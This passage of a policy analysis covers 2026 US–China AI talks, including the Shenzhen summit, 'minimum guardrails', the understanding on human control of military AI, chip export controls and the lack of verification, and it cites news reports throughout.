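On November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides planned to share methods for testing advanced models. Bessent also expected them to exchange ideas on keeping human judgement in command.

Trump and Xi met on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither government appears to have published a text defining these guardrails or announced a separate session of the dialogue in November. The leaders may regard their own meeting, where they discussed AI, as the promised exchange, but there is no public sign that specialists met to compare their testing methods.

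The most specific result concerned weapons. The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). This covers much more than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it rests on Bessent's account, and "major" could exclude most uses of an autonomous drone. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. That same week in Geneva, American diplomats were resisting binding limits on autonomous weapons.

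Trump told the other leaders at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Xi's position is more cooperative, but he had not offered inspections of Chinese data centres, so he had conceded little.

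Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The United States and the Soviet Union also restricted trade with each other throughout their arms talks, so the timing does not prove that the Americans were insincere. The controls may even give the United States something to offer in return for verification, since looser controls were one of Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. However, the controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which a registry that relied on sales records from TSMC and Nvidia would miss. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions would push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency.

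### The stage the talks have reached

The United States and China are still mainly at the awareness stage. Both governments now say that AI creates shared risks and that serious incidents in one country could concern the other. Even this shared view is not entirely secure, because Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

China and the United States have made a small start on policy design with the incident channel and the understanding on military AI. Neither yet meets the usual test for that stage, which is whether an outsider could tell if a government had complied. The channel would pass if it had a written definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one. Trump and Xi have another chance to agree on both, because they plan to meet for a fourth time this year at a summit in the United States, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*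 (2026).

The talks include no joint oversight or verification. Sharing methods would help each country test its own models, but would not let it see the other's results.

So far, the two governments have moved gradually, as Amodei recommended, although they began with alerts, which he had put last. They haven't needed verification because they have not promised to limit anything. They would need it if they discussed a cap on training, since neither could safely take the other's word. Meanwhile, work on verification tools and audits of American companies can continue, though a president who opposes robust regulation is as much an obstacle to national rules as to a treaty.
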